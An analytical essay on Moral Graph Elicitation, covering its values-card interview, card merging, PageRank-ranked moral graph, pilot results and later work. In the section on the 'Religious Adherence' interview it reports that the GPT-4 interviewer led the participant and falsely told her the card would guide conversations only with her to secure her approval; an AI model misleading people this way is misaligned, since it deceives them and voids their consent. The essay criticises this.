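# The chatbot values interview in Moral Graph Elicitation

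## What the interview is looking for

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a method for finding out what a large group of people value, in a form that developers could use to train a language model. It starts with an interview, in which a chatbot running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 asks a participant what ChatGPT should take into account when a user brings it a contentious question. The chatbot then writes up the answers as a "values card", with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things the participant attends to when making choices of that kind.

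After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers train it further by rewarding some replies over others, so they need a standard for deciding which replies to reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid workers compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they pick. In constitutional AI, a language model compares them using a short list of written principles. The interview in MGE is meant to help draw the standard from the public's values. In MGE, such a standard is called an alignment target, meaning a data structure that developers can turn into a training objective.

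But when people are asked directly for their values, they "usually resort to talking about goals, norms, rules or slogans", according to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what she should do. One participant thinks ChatGPT should send her to the local religious leader, which is a rule. Another answers "her body, her choice", which is a slogan. From either answer, a developer learns roughly which side the participant is on, but very little about what a good reply would contain.

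In *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's first report on the project, Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord make a similar complaint about opinion surveys. In the World Values Survey, 60,000 people around the world say whether they agree with statements such as "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith," but not what faith or science protects in their lives. Edelman and Klingefjord suspect that these underlying reasons would overlap much more than the answers do, and the whole interview relies on their being right.

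### Origins

Edelman and Klingefjord of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed the process in 2023 under the name Democratic Fine-Tuning (DFT). OpenAI funded the work through a programme it announced that May in *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in setting rules for AI systems democratically. OpenAI chose the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, according to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024).

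The design appeared in August 2023 in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*. A trial with 500 Americans followed, and the report on it came out in October. An academic paper published in March 2024 added a third author, Ryan Lowe, who did most of his work on it while a researcher at OpenAI. That paper introduced the name MGE and narrowed the project's scope. It divides aligning a model to human values into three steps: eliciting the values, reconciling them into a target, and training a model on that target. It covers the first two and leaves training to future work.

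### From criteria to cards

"Value" is a vague word, and Klingefjord and colleagues spend much of their 2024 paper making it more precise. They want a definition that ordinary people can understand, that is clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and that allows some way of reconciling different people's values. They quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who describes values as "natural or non-natural facts about what is good or bad", and object that nobody could put this into practice.

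Moral Graph Elicitation starts from the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of values, which its creators paraphrase as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In their example, you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend, and you might look for one that is open and allows an intimate conversation. Being open matters only because you can't eat at a closed restaurant, whereas intimacy counts as a value because it is part of what you care about in the friendship.

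Taylor's own idea is a little different. According to Meijer's *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (2018), Taylor distinguishes two ways of assessing one's desires. Someone at the beach who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry simply because they feel like vanilla is making a weak evaluation. Someone who abandons the ice cream to save a drowning child sees saving a life as worthier than eating, and would rather be a person who wants to save the child. Taylor calls this strong evaluation, which is characterized by "distinctions of worth".

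A taste for vanilla is hardly instrumental to anything, so it might count as a value under the bare wording of the paraphrase. Klingefjord and colleagues exclude it by adding that a value must connect the choice to something the chooser wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", a requirement that largely fills the role of worth in Taylor's account. But Taylor, as Meijer quotes him, also holds that strong evaluations do not get their validity from our desires or choices; they stand independent of both and supply standards for judging them. The interview does not require this independence. The chatbot asks only what the participant regards as part of living well, which it can at least do in a conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the line between intrinsic and instrumental is "a bit vague" and do not try to defend it.

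Even with this definition, few people could list their criteria on request, so the interviewer asks about their attention instead. Research on sequential choice treats a decision as a series of smaller ones, in each of which a person keeps or drops an option for some reason. If people choose this way, following their attention through these steps should reveal the criteria they use. The interviewer can ask in plain words what they looked at, what they noticed and what they were checking for. The answers are recorded as a bulleted list of "attentional policies", the criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. "Policy" here means a standing habit of where to look.

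Edelman had proposed something close to this before the OpenAI grant existed. Economists often use people's choices, or "revealed preferences", to infer what benefits them. In a draft paper, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) proposed "attention policies" as an alternative source of information. He acknowledged that revealed preferences are hard to replace because they are simple, robust and applicable to nearly everything, and that any alternative would have to match those strengths.

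The last step applies Taylor's filter to the list. An attentional policy is "constitutive" if the person considers attending to it part of living well, and not merely a means to something else. At the restaurant, checking the opening hours and looking for a quiet corner are both attentional policies, but only looking for a quiet corner might be constitutive. The paper's final definition of a value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared choice context. A values card displays one such set. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord (2024) told the audience to ignore the card's title and description, which a model generates, because the important part is the list underneath.

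### A card beside a word, a rule and a preference

The paper's best illustration is honesty. Under this definition it is several values, and Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards for it:

- **Epistemic Humility** belongs to someone who attends to doubts about a claim that arise from the limits of their methods, and to the clarity that comes from separating facts from speculation.
- **Honest Exchange** belongs to someone who looks for precise phrasings, because others might misread the words, and for openings in which the other person can share what they know.
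- **Embodied Authenticity** belongs to someone who notices sensations of openness or constriction while speaking, and takes them as a sign of whether they fully endorse what they are saying.

All three people would say they value honesty, but they would behave differently in the same conversation, and so should models trained on their different cards. The first card suggests a model that states how strong its evidence is, and the second suggests one that checks whether the user has understood it. The third is harder to apply, since a language model has no body in which words could resonate. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge the general difficulty, because the interview asks people which values they themselves would use in responding, and the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from the best ones for a human.

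A single word like "freedom" is not enough to specify how a model should act. Klingefjord cited a principle from the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's model, under which the model should choose the reply that most supports "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". He pointed out that his idea of freedom may be entirely different from yours, and the word doesn't specify when it applies. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a later paper by Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a model that developers have instructed to be helpful. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts, and each of these is helpful in some sense.

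Klingefjord and colleagues compare the possible kinds of guidance for the abortion question. The table below follows theirs, with the criteria slightly shortened.

| Kind of guidance | Left-leaning version | Right-leaning version |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | Leftist abortion policies | Rightist abortion policies |
| Rule | "Pro-choice" | "Follow the word of the religious leader" |
| One-word value | Freedom, agency | Authority, tradition |
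| Criteria from participants' cards | Encourage her to make her own choice, with no other agenda; find actions that affirm her autonomy | Help her find people in her life with more wisdom and experience; help her see her life through the eyes of someone older |

The "preference" row is the weakest part because a position on abortion law does not answer the girl's question. Edelman and colleagues later gave a clearer example, a ranking that puts "recommend keeping the baby" above "recommend abortion", or the reverse. They object that rankings leave out reasons. Someone may rank career above relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others, and a system given only the ranking cannot tell which.

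The left and right versions conflict in the first three rows of the table, but they don't obviously conflict in the last. One reply could leave the decision to the girl and also point her towards an older person she trusts. Edelman and Klingefjord hoped to find this kind of overlap, and the criteria did come from real participants in their trial. However, the paper chose the table's layout, which cannot show how often a person who starts from a given slogan ends up with the criterion printed beneath it. The criteria also don't address whether abortion is wrong, which was the whole point for some participants. That is an objection to the definition itself and needs separate treatment.

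### What the cards are for, and why they take this form

The moral graph is built from the cards. Participants look at pairs of cards and judge whether a person who moved from one value to the other, in a given context, would have become wiser. If enough of them agree, an arrow links the first card to the second. In the parenting case, for example, an arrow runs from instilling discipline in a child to igniting the child's curiosity. The plan was then to train a model to reply according to the values judged wisest for the situation.

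For that plan to work, someone has to be able to tell whether a reply follows a card. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report describes the items on a card as "evaluation criteria" that a human reviewer or another model could use to score replies. It seems plausible that "did the reply help her find people with more life experience?" is easier to answer than "did the reply respect tradition?", but so far this is supported by argument and illustration. Klingefjord and colleagues print one sample conversation, between one of themselves and a GPT-4 that looks up suitable cards before each reply, and contrast it with how vaguely constitutional principles apply to the same dialogue. The conversation shows how the mechanism works, but measuring the advantage would take independent raters scoring many replies against cards and against one-word principles, to see which produces more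 agreement. In 2025 Edelman and colleagues still listed as an open research question whether values gathered this way can "reliably guide AI agent behavior in ways users would endorse", and described the wider family of structured value models as "still mostly theoretical".

The format should also let two people find out whether they share a value, since they can compare lists rather than just the word they both use. In its August 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed treating two differently worded values as identical if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. In the trial, a language model applied a version of this test to each new card, and when it found a match, the participant saw the existing card instead. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% of participants felt the card they ended up with after this merging represented them well. This is evidence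 that people will accept a card produced by somebody else's interview, but it doesn't show whether they can tell a shared value from a merely similar one. A stricter test would also show them cards that are similar but don't match, and count how many they rejected.

The remaining argument concerns manipulation. A campaign can teach a million people a slogan in a week, but Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a value someone has never lived by should be "somewhat more difficult to fabricate", because only people who regularly act on a value learn the path of attention that goes with it. In support, they offer an experiment in which a language model rated how ideological each participant's opening message was. The ratings did not correlate with participants' answers to a survey question on whether the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about.

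That result answers the reasonable worry that ideologically committed people would feel the interview had tried to convert them. It is little evidence about faking, because nobody in the trial was told to fake anything, and the paper limits its claim to well-meaning participants who have picked up a slogan on an issue they haven't thought much about. The argument also assumes that the telling details come from the participant's experience, but GPT-4 writes the text of the card and can produce a fluent list of things to attend to for almost any value. How hard a value is to fake therefore depends on how much the chatbot draws out of the person before it starts to write.

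## How the chatbot gets from an opinion to a values card

In the 2023 pilot, each participant first picked one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT, all of which Klingefjord and colleagues had made divisive on purpose. One is the Christian girl's question about abortion. In another, a parent whose 10-year-old refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer asks how to make him behave. The third is a request to describe the weapons that rioters used when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

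The chatbot then asks the participant to help work out how ChatGPT should respond to "questions like this one" by saying what the response should consider, rather than by writing the response. The Meaning Alignment Institute argues in its October 2023 report that people will always disagree about exactly how a model should respond, but can agree much more about what it should take into account. Many people still answer with a rule or a slogan, and the chatbot spends the rest of the conversation trying to find the value behind it.

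GPT-4 improvises its follow-up questions under standing instructions. Klingefjord and colleagues put the text of those instructions in the project's public code repository and summarise them in the paper as four strategies, which the chatbot can combine.

### Four ways of asking

The chatbot usually starts with **similar choices**, asking what the participant pays attention to when they make choices based on the value they are trying to describe. For example, if someone wants ChatGPT to be kind to the girl, the chatbot might ask what they look for when they are being kind to someone. A useful answer would name something specific, such as ways to empathise with her or mentors who could guide her.

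If the participant gives a rule or a slogan, the chatbot can look for the underlying good by asking what they pay attention to when deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to enable. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives two examples. Someone who would send the girl to the local religious leader may think she should have wise mentors in her life. Someone who says "her body, her choice" may be acknowledging that people have to live with the decisions they make.

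In its August 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute also planned to use this kind of question on answers it considered "bad values", such as white supremacy and "making the suckers pay". The chatbot would look for a more relatable motive behind the answer, such as protecting one's community or taking agency over one's situation, and the participant would have to agree that it captured what they really cared about. A participant therefore could not submit white supremacy as a value, even a sincerely held one, and a card about protecting their community would no longer mention whom they wanted to protect it from.

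Some people can't answer either kind of question in the abstract. The chatbot can then ask for a story about a time when they lived by this value or a similar one, and ask what they paid attention to. The best stories are about what the paper calls meaningful choices, in which people feel that their character is at stake and see the options as noble or base, not just as more or less useful. Most parents could probably tell such a story about a disobedient child. The January 6 question looks harder because few people have had to describe a riot to a stranger, so a participant would need to draw on a similar experience, such as telling a friend an uncomfortable truth.

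**Role models** are the last resort, for participants who can't think of a story. The chatbot asks about someone they admire for embodying the value, and what that person would pay attention to when making a choice. The answer is a guess about someone else's attention, so although it may still describe a good value for a language model, it weakens the argument that cards are hard to fake because people learn habits of attention only by living them.

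### Checking the list and writing the card

Once the chatbot has a set of attentional policies, it is instructed to check that they are constitutive and not merely instrumental. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a sanity check but give no standard question for it in the paper.

The undated *VET Worksheet*, a guide for human interviewers, uses the same vocabulary and suggests one way to do it. The interviewer asks whether the subject would still choose to live this way if any single benefit disappeared. Someone who listens carefully to colleagues only to win a promotion would stop if the promotion were no longer available, but someone who sees listening as part of treating people well would continue. The interviewer also repeats back what they have written at each step and asks what fits and what to discard.

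According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's page describing its tools, the chatbot also uses this check to make sure it is not "incepting values in people's minds" or settling on a value that just sounds good.

A separate prompt then has the model turn the policies into a card, on which each item starts with a capitalised word such as "MOMENTS" or "OPPORTUNITIES". The Meaning Alignment Institute wanted wording that people with different ideologies could accept. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, having a model write the cards also lets designers adjust how specific they are, so that a card applies to situations the participant never discussed. Either aim could lead the model away from what the participant said. As a safeguard, participants see the card and can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

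### When two cards count as one

The system merges cards that express the same value. If each participant's card stayed separate, 500 interviews would produce nearly 125,000 possible pairs to compare, and nobody could tell which values people shared. The system keeps a pool of canonical cards, which starts empty. When an interview produces a new card, the system searches the pool for similar cards before adding anything to it.

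It does this using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A computer can then find related texts by measuring the distance between their lists. The system computes a card's embedding from its attentional policies, not its title or summary, so two cards called "Honesty" could end up far apart if their policies differ.

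Being close is not enough for a match. A language model also compares the new card with its neighbours, and Klingefjord and colleagues allow a merger only if all of the following are true:

- Someone told to follow one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
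- The cards are about equally detailed.
- The people behind the cards would regard any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree that both cards should be corrected to match.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the canonical card instead of their own and is immediately asked how well it represents what they care about. Otherwise, the new card is added to the pool. The pilot ended with 85 cards, so the pool kept the cards of at most 85 of the 500 participants.

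This favors whoever describes a value first. Under the last condition, both people would agree to correct their cards, but the paper's procedure has no step for correcting the canonical card, so the earlier wording stays even if a later participant describes the same value better. The paper also doesn't explain what happens when a participant wants to edit a canonical card, which by then represents other people too.

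Klingefjord and colleagues believe they could raise the share of participants who feel well represented by a merged card from 95% to 99%, for example by using the approvals to adjust the embeddings. However, participants had not seen the original cards that the merged ones replaced, so they could compare a merged card only with their memory of the conversation. That is enough to notice a plainly wrong card, but perhaps not a missing detail. It would have been more informative to show people both cards, without saying which was theirs, and ask which they preferred.

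### From "murder" to "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues print one complete interview, on the abortion question. In the first message, the participant tells the girl to do what Jesus would want, says that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and ends with "You would be committing murder". Their rating prompt scored this as the most ideological of all the opening answers to that question. They present the interview as a success because the process still found the person's constitutive attentional policies. The interview shows how a card can drift from what the participant said, but it is an extreme case, so we can't infer from it how often the chatbot behaved this way with the other 499 participants. Estimating that would require taking a random sample of transcripts and tracing each card back to what the participant said.

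Her first message gives a rule and reasons for it. The chatbot responds by asking for a personal story, though the natural follow-up would be to ask about the underlying good. It also summarizes her view, saying that she values life as sacred and believes in "aligning actions according to religious teachings". The sacredness of life is her own idea, but "religious teachings" is the chatbot's phrase and is broader than anything she wrote, since she wrote specifically about Jesus and God. She replies with a commandment but no story. The chatbot tries again, combining her history with the question about similar choices. It asks whether there was a difficult decision in which her faith guided her, and what she paid attention to.

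This time she answers frankly. When she was in college, and already a Christian, she once thought she was pregnant, and she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. So her story is about a choice her faith did not guide. The chatbot replies that she seems to have been "torn" between her situation and her faith, which she hadn't said, and asks what she pays attention to when she thinks about that time. It is still asking about her past, but now about what she notices when remembering, whereas an attentional policy is supposed to be what someone notices when choosing.

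She says she has matured in her faith and is no longer pro-choice. The chatbot suggests that she values "maturation and reflection", and asks what she attends to in such moments. She says she thinks about how others would feel and doesn't just focus on herself. She also remembers being scared and worried, and not fully considering the outcome of her actions.

In its next summary, the chatbot turns all of this into a description of how she makes decisions. It says that she pays attention to her own fear and worry, considers the feelings of others, and reflects on the full outcomes of her actions. But the fear came from a single episode, and she had failed to consider the outcomes. The chatbot then asks whether these elements "open up new possibilities" and help her find the right path, not whether the summary is right. She repeats the phrase and says they will if she remembers to look to the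 Bible. The chatbot asks whether consulting the Bible makes her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both in nearly the same words. Before the pilot, the Meaning Alignment Institute had warned that the chatbot could "lead the witness" in this way.

These last two rounds of questions are the closest the interview comes to the constitutive check, but they are a poor version of it. The chatbot asked what consulting the Bible does for her. Following the *VET Worksheet*, it would have asked whether she would still consult the Bible if doing so gave her no confidence at all. She would very probably have said yes. The chatbot also didn't ask about a role model, although she had named one in her first sentence.

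The card that follows is titled "Religious Adherence" and summarized as "ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs." The table pairs each of the card's four policies with the closest match in the conversation.

| Policy on the card | Nearest source in the conversation |
|---|---|
| "SITUATIONS where the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions" | The chatbot's request for a decision guided by faith, and her later remark that the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance |
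| "FEELINGS of loyalty and blessing when adhering to religious principles" | None; the feelings she mentioned were fear and worry |
| "ACTIONS that align with the user's religious beliefs" | The chatbot's first summary, and her later agreement that the Bible keeps her aligned with her values |
| "CONSEQUENCES of not adhering to religious beliefs" | Her regret that she had not considered the outcome of her actions |

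GPT-4 may have invented the loyalty and blessing, or they may have come from an earlier participant, if a card like this was already in the pool. The card's omissions matter more. It doesn't mention the sacredness of life or the baby's pain, which were the reasons for her answer. It also omits her remark about thinking of how others would feel, which was arguably the best attentional policy in the conversation because it was specific, in her own words, and something a chatbot could act on.

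The card also leaves out her Christianity. The chatbot had already replaced the Bible with "religious texts" in one of its summaries, but she doesn't object until she sees the card. She answers "Yes exactly," but says this holds only if the person is a Christian, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate hers. She has understood the card correctly, since "the user" could be of any religion.

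The chatbot replies that the card is specific to the participant and "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". It says that ChatGPT would instead respect the beliefs of a user of another faith, and asks whether she would be satisfied with the card as it is. She says no, because she cannot encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then explains that the purpose is to learn how her values might guide ChatGPT's interactions "with you specifically", and asks whether the card is accurate for those. She answers, "Yes but only with fellow Christians," and the chatbot thanks her for submitting her value.

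The chatbot misinformed her about the project's purpose. The Meaning Alignment Institute said the goal was "one fine-tuned model" that would work for Republicans, for Democrats and across cultures. The interview had opened with the question of how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's, with no mention of a personal version. The reassurance was partly true, because the moral graph ties values to contexts and no card would apply to every conversation. But those contexts are phrases such as "when advising someone in distress", and they don't limit a card to the person who supplied it. Whatever agreement she gave depended on a false account of how the project would use her answer.

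The chatbot twice asked the participant to approve the existing text of the card. It could have added the word "Christian", which would have suited the question she was answering, since the girl in it is a Christian. The paper includes no revised version. As printed, the card would have ChatGPT help a Muslim user adhere to Islam, which she had three times refused to support.

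## How the cards became a graph, and what the 2023 pilot measured

"Religious Adherence" became one of the cards in the pilot's final pool. A pool of cards alone can't guide a model, because several cards may fit the same conversation and lead to different replies. To choose between them, Klingefjord and colleagues had participants judge which cards were wiser. The researchers rejected a vote because values suit particular circumstances and people refine them as they learn, so popular values would represent "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

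The 500 participants came from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research. The sample was matched to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, but not by religion, which bears directly on the abortion question. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes. Participants used an average of about 35,000 tokens each, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The resulting graph had 85 cards joined by 100 arrows, or "edges".

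### Stories about becoming wiser

One value counts as "wiser" than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other one there. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the other, or balance the other against further concerns. In the parenting case, participants saw no improvement in moving from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment, or the reverse. A parent who made either move would just have started caring about something else, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a "shift in focus".

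To help people apply this definition, the system shows them a story about someone who moved from one value to the other. GPT-4 writes the stories in the background while the study runs. It groups cards that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For a pair of cards, it writes notes on what both values are really about, what the person came to understand about the first value, and how each item on that value's list changes. It then turns these notes into a short first-person story.

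The paper includes the story that leads from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", for the context "When motivation is an issue". GPT-4 classified both values as being about achievement and personal growth. The story's narrator used to follow routines and role models but often felt exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy research, and the narrator concluded that curiosity drives growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way.

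Participants read the story beside the two cards and say whether the narrator became wiser. Each participant judges three stories, which the system picks for their similarity to the participant's own card.

The astronomy story is rather one-sided evidence. It makes discipline sound miserable, and its narrator is pursuing a hobby, while the boy in the parenting question already has something he will happily do for hours and his parent wants him to do his homework. GPT-4 could presumably have written an equally convincing story in reverse, about someone who drifted from one enthusiasm to the next until discipline helped them finish something. Klingefjord and colleagues write the stories to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They could find out by showing half the participants the reverse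 story. If many of them also said its narrator had become wiser, the arrow would reflect the storytelling more than the values.

### From answers to arrows

The two accounts of the pilot give different rules for drawing an arrow. In the 2024 paper, participants could answer yes, no or not sure, and an arrow required a majority to agree that one value was wiser in that context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report lists four possible answers: the move made the person wiser, it made them less wise, the two values were unrelated or parallel concerns, or the participant was unsure. It also describes a stricter rule with two tests:

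- **Direction.** If a substantial minority thinks the arrow should point the other way, the system discards it.
- **Low entropy.** Entropy measures how scattered the answers are. With four possible answers, it ranges from 0 bits if everyone agrees to 2 bits if the answers split evenly. The system discards pairs with high entropy.

Suppose ten people judge a pair. If six say "wiser" and four say "less wise", the pair passes the majority rule but should fail the direction test. If six say "wiser", two say "unrelated" and two are unsure, nobody disputes the direction, but the entropy is about 1.4 bits. Whether that is too high depends on a cut-off that is in the project's code but not in the report.

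According to the report, 71 pairs had enough votes to consider, and only 2 of them dropped out because people disagreed about the direction. That leaves at most 69 arrows, compared with 100 in the paper. The paper's looser rule may explain the difference, but neither document discusses the discrepancy. Each arrow also had few judgments behind it. 500 people judged three stories each, so there were at most 1,500 judgments, an average of 15 for each of the paper's 100 arrows even if none went to pairs that failed.

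The Meaning Alignment Institute takes the low number of disputes as a sign that people agree about values much more than we usually think. GPT-4 probably produced some of that agreement, since it chose pairs in which one value already looked like an improvement and then wrote a story in favour of the change. The paper also reports only one small cycle, a set of arrows that led back to where they started, and the ranking ignored those arrows.

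According to the report, which gives no count, there were many cases where a Republican and a Democrat backed different values but agreed that a third was wiser than either. The rule for drawing arrows ignores party, so this agreement didn't result from how the graph was built, as it would have in a system designed to promote statements with cross-party support. It could still have come from the stories, because Republicans and Democrats read the same ones.

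### Why the most popular card can lose

Once the arrows are in place, the system ranks the cards for each context using PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. PageRank treats a link as a recommendation and gives it more weight if the linking page is highly recommended. In the moral graph, an arrow passes a card's score to the card that participants judged wiser.

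An invented example shows what this does. Suppose five people judge card A wiser than card B, and two other people judge card D wiser than card A. In each round, every card passes on 85% of its score, the usual setting, and the system shares the remaining 15% equally among the three cards. B passes its 85% to A, and A passes its 85% to D. No arrow leaves D, so it spreads its 85% evenly over all three. The scores settle when they satisfy these equations:

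B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3

A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D/3)

D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D/3)

| Card | Direct votes | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.34 |
| D | 2 | 0.47 |
| B | 0 | 0.18 |

Card A gets the most direct votes, but D ranks highest under PageRank because A's support passes on to D. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know, then asking those people the same question, and so on.

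The equations don't use the numbers five and two. B passes its score along only one arrow, so A gets the same amount whether five people drew that arrow or fifty. A card's position in a chain can therefore matter more than the number of people behind it, which makes thinly supported arrows more worrying. The method also assumes that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B, even though nobody in the example compared D with B. Klingefjord and colleagues say this assumption seems to hold for at least one step and needs more research.

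### What participants thought of it

The interview succeeded by the project's own measures. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants reached a values card and 89.1% felt well represented. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's report, 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. Republicans were somewhat more positive than Democrats about both representation and clarity, which is encouraging because the project could easily have appealed to only one side.

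Opening messages were rated for ideology from 1 to 5, based on whether they echoed political talking points, judged other people's lives or tried to persuade the reader. The lack of correlation with these ratings suggests that people who began with slogans felt about as well represented as everyone else. It doesn't settle whether a participant's approval shows that a card is accurate.

After seeing other people's values, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about them and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The October 2023 report's summary describes this as respect "for those across the political divide". The report later explains that the survey asked about respect for other participants in general, so someone could have said yes after reading cards from people who voted the same way.

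The most striking result is that 89% accepted where their own value ended up. Researchers showed participants their value alongside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether their value was in a fair position. However, the project's papers describe the result in several ways:

| Where the figure appears | What 89% of participants agreed with |
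|---|---|
| Results section of the 2024 paper | Their value ended up in a fair position |
| Abstract of the same paper | The final moral graph was fair |
| Appendix of the same paper | The winning value deserved to rank ahead of their own |
| *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) | Both the process and its output were fair |

These are different claims. A losing candidate can accept an election as fair and still think the voters chose badly. The appendix also applies the figure only to people whose value others had judged less wise, while the results section applies it to participants in general. The results section is the best guide because it describes what people saw and were asked. They saw three cards, so they could not judge the whole graph.

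The difference matters for "Religious Adherence". It lost to a card called "Faith-anchored personal growth", which asks ChatGPT to consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this result as a second step away from ideology, after the interview, and say that most participants who began with an ideological answer were impressed by the winning value. They don't say what the woman behind "Religious Adherence" thought of the winning card. She had told the girl that an abortion would be murder, and the winning card would leave the decision to the girl's conscience. It's hard to imagine her calling that card wiser, even if she thought her own had lost fairly.

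### The comparison with Pol.is

To have a comparison for the high satisfaction scores, Klingefjord and colleagues also tested the main existing alternative, Collective Constitutional AI (CCAI), which Anthropic published in 2023. In CCAI, members of the public use a website called Pol.is to submit statements about how a model should behave and to vote on one another's submissions. The statements with broad support become principles for training the model.

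The researchers ran two Pol.is studies, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated Anthropic's study, using the same request to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and the first 25 of its starting statements. The other asked the abortion question from the pilot and used 25 opening messages from the MGE interviews as its starting statements. MGE scored higher than CCAI on every survey question the researchers considered relevant.

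The second study is the fairer comparison because both groups considered the same question, but their experiences were still very different. A chatbot interviewed each MGE participant individually to work out what mattered to them, whereas Pol.is participants mostly voted on short remarks by strangers. Those remarks were raw opening messages, which the interview is designed to improve. The higher scores could therefore come from the personal attention, the better-written cards or the graph. Putting the finished cards to a Pol.is vote would help separate these explanations. If people were just as happy with that, the graph would not be adding much to their sense that the process was legitimate.

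Neither group had used a model trained on the results. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected satisfaction to fall once moral graphs had consequences that some people disliked.

### Do the values generalise, and does expertise rise?

The paper makes two claims that go beyond participants' opinions of the process. The first is that a card written for one question also applies to other questions. This matters because nobody can interview the public about every situation a model will face. To test this claim, the researchers showed participants a mix of cards from all three questions and asked which would be wise to use for the question they had chosen. Participants picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3% of the time.

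This apparent near-perfect generalisation partly reflects how the system chose the cards. According to a footnote, it took the 12 most popular and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed only the top six. Someone answering the abortion question would see a card from the weapons question only if it resembled what they had already said they valued. Cards that made no sense outside their original question had mostly been filtered out before anyone could reject them. The result does suggest that similar values appeal to people across different questions, but to find out how many cards generalise, the researchers would need to show people a random selection.

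The second claim is that the process brings expert values to the top without anyone having to decide in advance who the experts are. For the abortion question, Klingefjord and colleagues counted women who had considered having an abortion as experts. A language model found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered one. These produced 20 different values, and the most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in about 13 of the conversations (22%). As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes.

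This shows that PageRank can promote a card that a simple vote would not, much as it did for card D, but it is weak evidence that expertise was the reason. The paper's abstract says that expert values "often" rise to the top, but the paper plots the progress of only one, and most experts had expressed a different value. We also don't know how common "Informed Autonomy" was among everyone else. If it was just as common among people with no experience of the subject, calling it an expert value would be misleading.

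The printed interview may contain a counterexample. The woman whose card was "Religious Adherence" had once thought she was pregnant and said she would have had an abortion. She arguably had the relevant experience, but her card lost. A proper test would follow all 20 values and compare them with equally popular values from people without that experience.

### What happened after the pilot

In October 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute planned to build a larger graph, with 100 questions instead of three and participants from around the world. It estimated that recruiting participants and running the language model would cost $50,000. The institute would then train a version of ChatGPT on the graph and test whether people preferred that version.

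The 2024 paper describes how the training could work. A model would write several replies to a question, and the system would identify the moral context and look up the highest-ranked card for it. Ratings of the replies against that card would guide the training. Because the context can change during a conversation, the system would repeat the lookup for each reply. If someone asked for advice and then started to panic, a different card could apply. Klingefjord and colleagues said they were already training a model on "a new, larger moral graph" and would soon know whether users preferred it.

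The project then moved away from interviews. In *Wise AI*, a funding page for the next stage, Klingefjord proposed to generate synthetic data, train an open model on it and have crowd workers evaluate the result. He warned that a moral graph might need to be bigger than expected before it improved much on existing methods. The page's final report says that the money came from other sources and gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute calls the larger graph a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" on its *Research Applications* page.

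In 2024, the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. To make its training data, the developers collected and generated harmful, heavy and exploratory questions. They then used a language model to identify what would be important to attend to in each situation and write a reply based on it. WiseLLama labels parts of its replies with the considerations behind them, so a reader can see which value each part is meant to reflect. This puts the format of the values card into practice, but the values came from a language model rather than the 500 participants. The release has no accompanying paper, and its description reports no evaluation by users.

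By 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute aimed to align companies, markets and governments with people's values, as well as AI systems. Its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a programme with this aim, involving more than 30 researchers. In the programme's main paper, Edelman and colleagues use MGE as their worked example of how to represent values with more structure than preferences or plain text. They report no new MGE data.

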